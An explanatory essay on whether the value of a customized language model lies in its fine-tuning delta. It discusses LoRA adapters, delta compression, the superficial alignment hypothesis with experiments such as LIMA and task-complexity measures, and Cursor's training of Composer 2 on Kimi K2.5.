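# Does the value of a customized language model lie in its fine-tuning?

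## What a fine-tuning delta is and what its value could mean

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine which token is likely to come next. Some developers publish these weights, so anyone can download and run the model. Many companies take such a model, called the base model, train it further (fine-tune it) for their own purposes, and sell access to the result. The fine-tuning delta is the difference between the customized weights and the base model's weights. Companies often guard it as a trade secret.

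Firms that sell customized models guard them in several ways. Some keep the model on their own servers and let customers send in questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) and similar releases of open models make the starting point free, so a specialist firm can also supply only an adapter, a small separate file of trained weights that a program applies to an unchanged base model, and let someone else host the base. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service for that case. An untrusted cloud operator stores the public base unencrypted and the adapter encrypted, and only a protected region of the processor decrypts the adapter. *LoREnc* (2026) covers users' own devices and also keeps the keys in protected hardware, but it encrypts the base model's weights as well as the adapters. Where the base is public, a thief who steals the adapter gains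 only what the adapter adds, because anyone could already download the rest.

The adapter can appear to add a lot. Li and colleagues tested theirs on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about bookings in which the model must turn what the customer has said into a structured record. Training on 3,000 conversations raised the share of exactly correct records by about 42 percentage points, to 65 percent, for a model with 4 billion weights, and by about 49 points, to 66 percent, for one with 8 billion. But a record counted as correct only if its formatting was strictly valid and it matched the expected record completely. A base model would have failed whether it misunderstood the customer or understood but laid out the record differently. The score does not separate these two failures, and much of the argument over what a delta is worth depends on the difference between them.

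### Kinds of training

Pretraining comes first and costs the most. The developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its weights to make the actual next token more probable. For example, the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" goes up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Some of the models in *K2-Horizon* were trained on about 22 trillion tokens.

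Researchers often reserve the term "base model" for the model this stage produces. But a company may also customize a model that its developer has already trained to follow instructions, as Li and colleagues did with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For that company, the instruction-following model is the base, and the delta includes only the changes made after downloading it.

Continued pretraining trains a model further on next-token prediction, using text from one domain, such as a hospital group's archive of discharge letters. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells this as a service for its Nova models. *Preparing data for CPT on Amazon Nova 2* recommends tens of billions of tokens, followed by training on instructions so that the model can use the new material.

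Supervised fine-tuning needs far less material, but people usually have to write or select it. The company pairs example inputs with the answers it wants, and the model learns to reproduce those answers. For example, the company might pair a complaint about a late parcel with a reply in its house style. AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning* lists brand voice as a typical use and suggests thousands to tens of thousands of examples per task.

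In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely, so nobody has to supply the right answer. A grader for programming tasks might run the model's code against a set of tests. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a grader that the customer programs. OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning service and no longer admits new users. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both forms of post-training, which is any training that follows pretraining.

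A company can also customize a product without changing the weights. In retrieval, software looks up documents when a question arrives and adds them to the prompt. A question about refunds, for example, reaches the model with the current refund policy. OpenAI's *Model optimization* mentions private databases as one source of such material. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, files and instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it scaffolding and distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that adds web access, content processing and a chat interface. The delta includes neither the document store nor the harness, so someone who steals an adapter doesn't get them, and the adapter may work poorly without them.

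### The delta and the adapter

A model keeps most of its weights in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. For each matrix the delta is a subtraction, position by position:

ΔW = W_fine − W_base

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and calls the result a task vector. Adding this vector to the base weights restores the fine-tuned model, and adding several task vectors can produce one model that handles several tasks. Work on storage uses the same subtraction. In *D-QRELO* (2026), the operator keeps one full copy of the base model and a compressed delta for each customized version.

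In a full fine-tune, training may change every weight, so the delta has as many entries as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper arrangement, low-rank adaptation, which has become the commonest kind of adapter. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and writes the change as a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = (α/r)BA

If W₀ turns a list of d_in numbers into a list of d_out numbers, A has r rows and d_in columns, while B has d_out rows and r columns. The trainer chooses the rank r, a small number, beforehand. Each row of A measures one feature of the layer's input, and the matching column of B is the change this feature makes to the output, so a rank of 16 allows sixteen such adjustments per matrix. The constant α scales these adjustments; Li and colleagues used α = 32 with r = 16, which doubles the product BA. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly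 like the base until training changes B.

A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights, all frozen. At rank 16, A and B each hold 16 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers, so 131,072 numbers are trained, or one for every 128 in the original matrix. Hu and colleagues applied the method at rank 4 to two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, and the file they had to store for each customized version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

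The product BA, however, is a full 4096 × 4096 matrix, so its owner can add it to W₀, run the merged model with no loss of speed, and later subtract it to recover the base. Anyone else who obtains the merged weights can subtract the public base to recover the delta. A company that locks away its adapter but leaves the merged weights exposed therefore hasn't protected the delta. Subtraction also produces a delta from a full fine-tune, even though no adapter file ever existed.

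*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 set of experiments by Thinking Machines Lab, found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized post-training datasets, provided the trainer applied it to all the layers. LoRA fell behind once the dataset exceeded what the small adapter file could store.

Full deltas contain a lot of redundant information. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) kept only the sign of each entry and one scaling number per matrix. For the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, this lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 22.7 to 20.2 percent; the untuned base scored 13.6. Compressing the same delta to rank 16 after training lowered the score to 7 percent or less, which is worse than the base. A delta from full fine-tuning is therefore not equivalent to a LoRA adapter, even where LoRA training would have reached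 the same quality. For a single 4096 × 4096 matrix, the full delta takes 33.6 megabytes at the usual 16 bits per number, the signs alone take 2.1, and a rank-16 adapter takes about a quarter of a megabyte, so file size is a poor guide to a delta's value.

### Four meanings of value

People who disagree about the value of fine-tuning are often measuring different things.

The most familiar measure of value is how much better the customized model performs than the base model on the task its owner cares about. The measured gain depends heavily on what the base model receives in its prompt. If it receives no instructions, examples or documents, the comparison will attribute to the adapter improvements that a good prompt might have produced without fine-tuning.

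A delta also contains information, which can be measured in bits. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the capacity of adapters by training them on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 704 bits of information. Random tokens follow no pattern, so an adapter can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. The LoRA adapters stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per trained number on a very small model, and 2 to 2.5 on larger ones. At 2 bits, they estimate, a rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights could hold about 10 megabytes, enough for several long books, though an adapter trained on an ordinary task need not use all of that capacity.

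A fine-tuning delta can contain very little information and still improve performance a lot. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a 7-billion-weight model's score on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent by training thirteen numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Supervised fine-tuning of an update that small reached only 83 percent. A course in arithmetic would not fit in 26 bytes. The thirteen numbers steer abilities already present in the frozen weights and would be meaningless to anyone without those weights.

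Rebuild cost is what an outsider who has the base model would have to spend to make an equally good delta. It can be much lower than what the owner spent, since the outsider skips the failed attempts and may have better tools. It varies widely with the kind of training. AWS lists a thousand examples as the starting point for supervised fine-tuning, while training on raw domain text takes billions of tokens or more. Outsiders who can query the finished product can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A stolen delta is worth no more to a competitor than its rebuild cost, unless the competitor wants it for what it contains.

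A delta's value could also mean the harm that would follow if its contents became known. Tan and colleagues mention clinical notes, customer conversations and proprietary code among the data behind adapters, and a leak would often hurt people other than the adapter's owner. The harm depends little on the number of bits leaked. Singling out one person among eight billion takes 33 bits, and one diagnosis from a list of 70,000 takes about 16 more, so a ruinous disclosure can fit in seven bytes. The harm also depends on whether an attacker can extract such a fact, which is not always possible even when the adapter contains it.

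Suppose an insurance broker owns two adapters for the same public model. It trained the first on 2,000 letters from its website so that the model would reply to customers in the firm's tone. Staff now send 80 percent of the model's drafts unchanged, up from 30 percent. The broker trained the second on 40,000 client files to sort incoming claims by type, which raised accuracy from 91 to 94 percent.

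The tone adapter improves performance far more, but the claims adapter probably holds more information, since its training data contained far more that the base model could not have predicted. Only the claims adapter's contents would do damage if exposed, because the client files record illnesses, debts and burglaries, whereas the letters were already public. A rival could rebuild the tone adapter in a few days from the broker's website. Rebuilding the claims adapter would take longer, because someone would have to collect or invent tens of thousands of claims and label them, but the rival could sort claims equally well without any of the broker's real files. The tone adapter could easily have been the more expensive one to replace, for example if the broker had arrived at its tone by paying editors to score drafts for a year, but its contents would still be harmless.

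So a claim that fine-tuning adds little may be true of the number of bits in the tone adapter even if the adapter saves many hours of work. Keeping the four meanings apart makes it easier to see where the main positions on customized models disagree. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that pretraining supplies almost all of a model's knowledge and ability, while later training mainly selects format and style. On this view, a delta on a public base contains little worth stealing. The opposing view is that specialized training makes a model dependable at work the base does badly or not at all, and that the delta captures a company's data and expert judgment. Others place the lasting value outside the weights, in the training data, tests, documents and harness that a company can reuse with the next base model when the current delta is out of date.

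## The view that pretraining supplies almost everything

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the superficial alignment hypothesis its name and its usual wording. It states that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining," and that alignment, the training that turns a next-token predictor into an assistant, then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users." A model pretrained on the web's forum quarrels, exam papers, recipes and manuals can continue a text in any of these forms. On this hypothesis, tuning only narrows the choice to one form, the helpful reply.

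If so, they reasoned, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a strong base model. Keeping its fine-tuning secret would then give a company little protection, since a rival with the same base model could collect a few hundred good examples and get about the same result.

### A thousand examples

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues took LLaMA, a pretrained Meta model with 65 billion weights. They selected 750 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote another 200 themselves and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The set combined a wide range of questions with answers in a single style, and came to about 750,000 tokens. They trained the model on it using supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, then asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of five other models on 300 new prompts.

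| Rival (April 2023) | LIMA's answer better | Neither clearly better | Rival's answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI's DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Google's Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Anthropic's Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The five models compared with LIMA are all obsolete, but the Alpaca row is still useful because it is the only one where both models started from the same base. Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples and LIMA on 1,000, yet Alpaca lost twice as often as it won. In experiments on a smaller model, better answers and more varied prompts improved the results, while extra examples of the same kind did little. Adding thirty handwritten conversations to LIMA's training data made it much better at dialogue.

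Zhou and colleagues counted ties with wins when they reported that LIMA's answers were equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. *MetaAI*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that this made a clear defeat sound like a near draw. It estimated that without ties LIMA would win 29 percent of the time against GPT-4 and 34 percent against Claude. It also complained that Zhou and colleagues had run no standard benchmarks and had tested safety on 30 prompts without giving the same prompts to the rival models. Some commenters thought this overstated. One argued that human judgment may be better than benchmarks, because benchmark questions leak into training data, and that GPT-4 was the hardest opponent available. The last point seems right. GPT-4 had a different base model, so LIMA's loss to it is weak evidence about whether a thousand examples brought out the abilities LLaMA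 already had.

The worry about preference judgments proved more serious. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 twice, once on LIMA's thousand examples and once on a thousand worked problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o judged the same answers using LIMA's own judging prompt, it chose the LIMA version's answer 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24 percent. It almost always chose a friendly, well-laid-out wrong answer over a terse right one. A thousand general examples can therefore win a preference contest while leaving most of a model's mathematical ability unused.

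### What tuning changes, token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, studied what tuning does by examining a model's output, which is more direct than counting examples. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position they then gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked where the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

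For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and its chat version, 77.7 percent of positions were unshifted across 1,000 questions, and 92.2 percent of tokens were in the base model's top three. In this pair and two others, only 5 to 7 percent of positions were shifted. The tokens at those positions tended to be ones like "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "cannot", or the number that opens a list. In an answer naming the Chihuahua, the breed's name, weight and length were at unshifted positions. The two models differed most over the first few tokens and less and less after that.

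If tuning mostly supplies a style and the opening of an answer, a prompt might supply them too. Lin and colleagues tested a method called URIAL, which places a general instruction and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in all, before every question. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the results from 1 to 5. With this prompt, the untuned Mistral-7B scored 4.63, against 4.44 for the version Mistral had tuned. The untuned 70-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 4.74, against 4.67 for its chat version. The untuned 7-billion-weight Llama 2 scored slightly below its chat version, at 4.33 against 4.47, but it had scored only 2.90 with a bare template. Tuning had also done some damage. When asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the prompted base model of Mistral gave the new name, while the tuned version denied that the name had changed.

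The result didn't extend to many other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tried the same prompt on MT-Bench, a test in which each question has a follow-up. All the prompted base models fell short of their official tuned versions except Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, the two on which Lin and colleagues had reported success. The prompted models did much worse on the follow-up questions, perhaps because the prompt contained no example of one. Lin and colleagues had warned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

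The token counts also overstate what the base model can do alone. At every position it continues a text that the tuned model has written up to that point, so it never has to reach the answer on its own. If the tuned model picks a better method in its fifth token, the next two hundred tokens can still count in the base model's favor. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured how much depends on those few choices in models that had learned mathematics by reinforcement learning. Between 83 and 98 percent of positions had barely changed, depending on the training method. But when the base model wrote the answers, substituting the tuned model's choices at a small fraction of positions restored the accuracy gains. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the tuned model's answers eliminated them.

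Supervised fine-tuning changes more positions than reinforcement learning does. Using Lin and colleagues' method, *The Imitation Game* (2026) found 78.9 percent of positions unshifted and 5.5 percent shifted after supervised training on reasoning problems. These figures are close to those from 2023. So the observation that tuning alters few tokens has held up well, but counting altered tokens doesn't measure how much each one matters.

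### The length of the shortest program

Some supporters of the hypothesis had counted training examples, others changed tokens, and others the trained numbers in an adapter. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) found a common unit for these, the length of a computer program in bits. Their paper at the machine learning conference ICML, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, is the most careful statement of the view so far.

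They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule that scores each answer. For school mathematics the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

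C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }

This program must contain everything it needs. To solve 90 percent of school mathematics problems, it would have to handle English sentences, work out which sums to do and then do them, so it would presumably be very long. Now suppose the program can also read the weights θ of a pretrained model, at no cost to its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

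Here P_θ is the program P with access to the weights. The difference between the two lengths, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the amount of information the model holds about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small, even at a high target score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for "small" and instead plot the best score they could reach at each length.

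No procedure can compute these minimum lengths in general, but any program that works sets an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote their programs in Python and counted the script plus any data or weights it loads, but not software libraries. Some programs contain a prompt, as in URIAL, and leave the model unchanged. Others contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before it answers anything. The rest contain an already trained adapter. Prompts gave the best scores at the shortest lengths, training examples in the middle range, and adapters at the longest.

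The programs use the pretrained model to compress the prompts and examples they store. A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. A worked solution that the model predicts well therefore takes very little space, while a random customer number cannot be compressed.

Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2 percent. Most of those bits were ordinary code. The script takes 3,704 bits in a program that contains a prompt and 2,832 in one that contains training examples, so the material about mathematics came to less than 200 bytes. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.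 On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase", the models needed a little over a megabyte to reach their best scores.

The same procedures achieved almost nothing without pretraining. Olmo3-7B's best GSM8K score was 1.1 percent when training started from random weights and 67.6 percent when it started from the pretrained weights. This comparison is probably the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because the adaptation methods and their training data were the same in both cases.

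However, pretraining alone can leave an ability hard to reach. To get the best GSM8K score out of the pretrained Olmo3-7B, Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed a program of 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, they needed about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. After the developers' own post-training, the models reached higher top scores, with SmolLM3 rising from 58.4 to 82.8 percent, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, improved scores very little. This may be partly because, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out, both developers had included GSM8K and IFEval training material in their post-training.

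That kilobyte is what remains to be added after post-training, which is itself far larger. Olmo3's developers used 45 billion tokens for post-training, 60,000 times as many as LIMA's but less than one percent of the 5.93 trillion they used in pretraining. A company that starts from a published instruction-following model gets the benefit of this work for free, and on tasks like these its own delta adds little. If the developers had published only the pretrained weights, their post-training delta would have been valuable enough to be well worth stealing.

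### Whether the rest is only format

Raghavendra and colleagues read the hypothesis as a prediction that scores should level off after a small number of examples, and they found that scores keep climbing. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D as a power law:

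P ∝ D^(1/b)

The constant b differs between models and tasks. If b were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. The law must fail before accuracy reaches 100 percent, but it held over the tested range.

They also asked GPT-4o to classify the models' mistakes. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew, and they tracked the total number of mistakes more closely than formatting errors did.

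Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their hypothesis does not require scores to plateau. Their definition includes the target score, and a higher target may need a much longer program. Olmo3-32B, for example, reached 72.2 percent with 545 bytes and 78.4 percent with about 151 kilobytes, the size of a typical photograph in the image collection ImageNet. The higher score took about 275 times as many bits, and even the largest programs did not improve much on it.

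This works as a defense of the claim about size, but it drops Zhou and colleagues' claim that later training teaches format. Under the 2026 definition, a program's length is the same whether its bits encode a polite opening or a better way of doing long division. Raghavendra and colleagues' error counts are evidence against the older claim about format, and the newer claim gives no reason to reject them.

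Another of their experiments tested knowledge, using 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended. They wrote two questions about each event. The direct question might ask who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the harder one who that singer's father is. They then fine-tuned the model on the direct questions and their answers. Accuracy on the harder questions, which were not in the training data, rose from 12 to 37 percent. For a version first trained on older material to answer in steps, it rose from 27 to 55 percent. So a model can learn some facts after pretraining and reason with them. But the version trained to answer in steps did better still, at 71 percent, when the news item was simply included in its prompt.

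Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from substance inside the network. A language model processes text through many layers into a list of numbers that summarizes it. A final matrix, W, converts this list into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the rest of the base model and trained a change to W that brought the model's predictions as close as possible to those of the tuned model. This change can make the model favor some words over others, but it can't alter how the model combines the earlier parts of the text. They call whatever the change captures superficial knowledge.

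For Llama 2 and its chat versions, the new output matrix reproduced all the gains in safety and avoiding toxic language. It recovered an average of 78 percent of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, and 58 percent of the gain on GSM8K. One problem is to find the total cost of an order of pastries. The base model added the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output matrix, it laid out the steps properly and got $204, $160 and $330, but incorrectly added them up to $894. The tuned model got the same three amounts and the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning had also improved the model's ability to combine information, which a change of wording could not do.

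Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to count only the last layer as superficial. They applied the method to Olmo3-7B and found that it produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives. Changing the full output matrix of the smaller Llama 2 model involves 131 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter that modifies every layer can be far smaller. Chen and colleagues measure how deep in the network a change lies, whereas Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how many bits it takes to write down.

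The size of the gain that Chen and colleagues set out to divide is also uncertain. They measured 3.7 percent on GSM8K for the untuned 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and 23 percent for its chat version. In their compression experiments, Liu and colleagues measured nearly the same score for the chat version but 13.6 percent for the untuned model, so about half of the apparent gain from tuning disappears under a different test setup. Chen and colleagues' new output matrix brought the model to 14 percent, hardly more than Liu and colleagues measured for the untuned model, so a good prompt might have supplied some of the gain they extracted.

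### From "small" to "worth little"

In *BitDelta: Your Fine-Tune May Only Be Worth One Bit*, Liu and colleagues compressed the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights to one bit per weight. They took the method's success across 17 fine-tuned models as evidence that fine-tuning adds much less information than pretraining. But one bit per weight is still a lot. For a model with 3 billion weights it comes to 3 billion bits, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the entire GSM8K training set they used at about 30 million bits. A program that contained the data and repeated the training would be about a hundred times shorter than the compressed changes.

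Even a very small number would not justify the word "worth" in that title without a further argument. Vergara-Browne and colleagues state that they measure only the finished program, not the procedure that produced it. A safe's combination fits on a scrap of paper, but its value depends on what is in the safe and how hard the combination is to find.

The adapter that Morris and colleagues trained is only 26 bytes, but it took a lot of work to train. It consists of thirteen 16-bit numbers, which have 2^208 possible settings, far too many to try one by one. To find good settings, they had the model go through GSM8K's 7,500 training problems three times, attempting each problem four times per pass, for a total of 90,000 graded attempts in one training run. They repeated the run for seven learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the numbers, and for three random starting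 points, bringing the total to nearly 1.9 million attempts.

A thief would save all of that work, but an honest rival who read the paper would save most of it too, because the problems and their answers are public and the paper reports which settings to try. The rival would then need only one training run on a fairly small model. If the owner had paid specialists to write 7,500 problems that exist nowhere else, the finished adapter could be just as small, but the rival would have no way to reproduce it. How hard the adapter is to rebuild depends on who has the problems and the means of grading them, which can't be inferred from the length of the program.

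*LIMA* and the task-complexity experiments provide some evidence about rebuild cost, and it favors the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 of their examples themselves and collected most of the rest from public websites. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues included prompts or training examples in their programs, they used samples from public datasets and did not search laboriously for ideal ones. A small delta that gives a model a pleasant manner or improves its school mathematics is also cheap to rebuild, so a company whose adapter does nothing more has little to protect.

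*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) also helps explain why a few examples can have a large effect. It proposes a measure of how much usable structure fine-tuning extracts from a training set and stores in the weights. One of its toy models shows that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule behind the data. Suppose a base model can already write dates in 1,024 formats, and fine-tuning only has to establish which one a firm uses. One well-chosen example identifies the format, which supplies ten bits. If the firm uses its own format that was not in the model's training data, one example may not be enough.

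All the main tasks in the 2026 experiments are of the easier kind. GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval are public, and the web is full of school arithmetic, French, and instructions like those in IFEval. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed fewer trained numbers than Llama models to do well on GSM8K, and they suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. We would expect a task to have low complexity given a pretrained model whenever the pretraining data already covers it. Low complexity on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about tasks that depend on facts the developer never had.

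A manufacturer might have 5,000 spare parts, each with an unpublished negotiated price. If roughly 1,000 prices are plausible for each part, the base model can only guess among them, and specifying the correct one takes about ten bits. A program that contains the whole list therefore needs about 50,000 bits for the prices, or about 6 kilobytes. Pretraining helps the model interpret a question about a price but does almost nothing to shorten the list. This delta is smaller than the 151 kilobytes that brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4 percent on public mathematics problems, but a competitor might pay a great deal for it and could not rebuild it from any public source.

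The two cases differ in how much the pretrained model shortens the program, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ). The reduction is presumably vast for school mathematics, and it is close to zero for the price list itself. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not measure this quantity, because nobody knows how to find a short program for school mathematics that works without a pretrained model. Their experiments measure only the second term, and on that measure the price list looks more superficial than the arithmetic.

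Averaging scores over a task's inputs can also hide value. Suppose one question in a thousand concerns a rare fault that destroys a turbine. A delta that teaches the model to recognize the fault raises the average score by at most a tenth of a percentage point. A program without that knowledge would score nearly as well, so the measured complexity might not reflect the one piece of knowledge the turbine's maker would pay to keep secret.

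## The view that specialised training supplies the value

Companies that sell customized models can accept half of the superficial alignment hypothesis, that pretraining supplies a model's general ability. But anyone can now download a model with that ability for free, so in their view a product's value has to come from what its maker adds. "Pre-training is kind of a commodity now," Eoghan McCabe, chief executive of the customer service company Intercom, told VentureBeat in spring 2026. He called post-training the hard part because it takes proprietary data and "proprietary sources of truth."

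A base model's training data includes many replies to complaints, but seldom a record of whether the reply resolved the complaint. Intercom has such records from Fin, its automated support agent, which was resolving almost 2 million customer issues a week when the company announced its new model. Intercom used real outcomes to decide which of the new model's answers to reward. Its *Announcing Fin Apex* argues that even an elite research team could not repeat the result without this data. The announcement also describes the leading general models as more intelligent than customer service requires, and open models as good enough to beat them at a particular job after the right training.

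If this view is correct, the delta captures something that takes years to collect and that neither the base model's developer nor a rival has. Stealing the delta would save a thief those years. The best-documented example comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor.

### How Cursor trained Composer 2

In Cursor's editor, a model works as an agent that searches a customer's files, edits them and runs commands until the job is done. In March 2026, Cursor launched its own model for this work, Composer 2, without saying which model it was built on. Users spotted references to Kimi, a family of open models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes the training.

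Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor chose it partly for its speed and partly for its results on internal tests of coding knowledge and of how well a model predicted Cursor's own code. The team then continued pretraining it on a large body of text that was mostly code, first in sequences of 32,000 tokens and later of 256,000. Finally, they briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks with supervised learning.

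The team tested whether continued pretraining helps the later stages by giving a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of it and then putting each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code after pretraining earned higher rewards. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that later training only selects a format, because more pretraining on code made the model a better programmer after identical reinforcement learning.

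Cursor trained Composer 2 with reinforcement learning in a copy of the software behind its product, so the model practiced with almost the same tools it would have in customers' sessions. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, how concise it was and how well it followed good engineering practice. Other rewards covered the model's behavior. For example, it lost points for leaving items on its to-do list unfinished. When other unwanted behavior appeared, such as long passages of reasoning in code comments, the team added new rewards to address it.

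Speed mattered too, but a developer who would happily wait an hour for a large redesign gets annoyed if a small correction takes five minutes. Cursor therefore used a penalty that rises quickly at first and then flattens out:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns that the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, the formula reduces to x/(1 + x). The first unit of effort adds 0.5 to the penalty and the eleventh adds less than 0.01, so the penalty strongly encourages the model to finish easy jobs quickly but does little to encourage it to cut hard ones short.

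Cursor trained all of Kimi's weights, so the full delta takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per number. The changes from one step of reinforcement learning to the next were much smaller, and Cursor compressed them to a few gigabytes so it could send them between data centers.

### What the training added

Cursor tested Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 in its own harness on three sets of tasks. CursorBench is an internal set based on the work of Cursor's engineers. Terminal-Bench contains a variety of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual consists mostly of isolated bugs from open-source projects. Moonshot has also reported scores from its own setup for the two public tests.

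| Percentage of tasks solved | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2, tested by Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | none | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

The training raised an open model's CursorBench score from far below those of the leading general models to about their level (63.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 58.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6). These gains, on demanding tasks, are much larger than one would expect from a prompt of a few hundred bytes.

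The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is harder to interpret. Composer 2 scores 8.6 points above Kimi when Cursor tests both models, but only 0.7 points above the score Moonshot reports for Kimi, and Cursor calls the two models' performance on this test similar. Cursor's prompt asked the model to solve the issue, with no instructions about writing or running tests, and Kimi had never been trained with Cursor's tools. Opus 4.6 scored only two points lower in Cursor's setup than in its developer's, whereas Kimi scored almost eight points lower. Much of the 8.6-point gain may therefore come from training with Cursor's tools and terse requests, and a better prompt could have replaced some of that training. The training is useful to Cursor's customers, who work with those tools, but less useful to a thief who runs the stolen weights in other software. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scores 10.9 points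 above Moonshot's figure for Kimi, so familiarity with the harness probably doesn't explain most of that gain.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, defended the model differently, saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* repeats the figure to support its claim that the base matters less than readers might think. In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, which starts from the same Kimi weights, and Cursor's *Composer* page gives the company's share of the compute as 85 percent. If both figures count compute the same way, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base for Composer 2, and almost six times as much for Composer 2.5.

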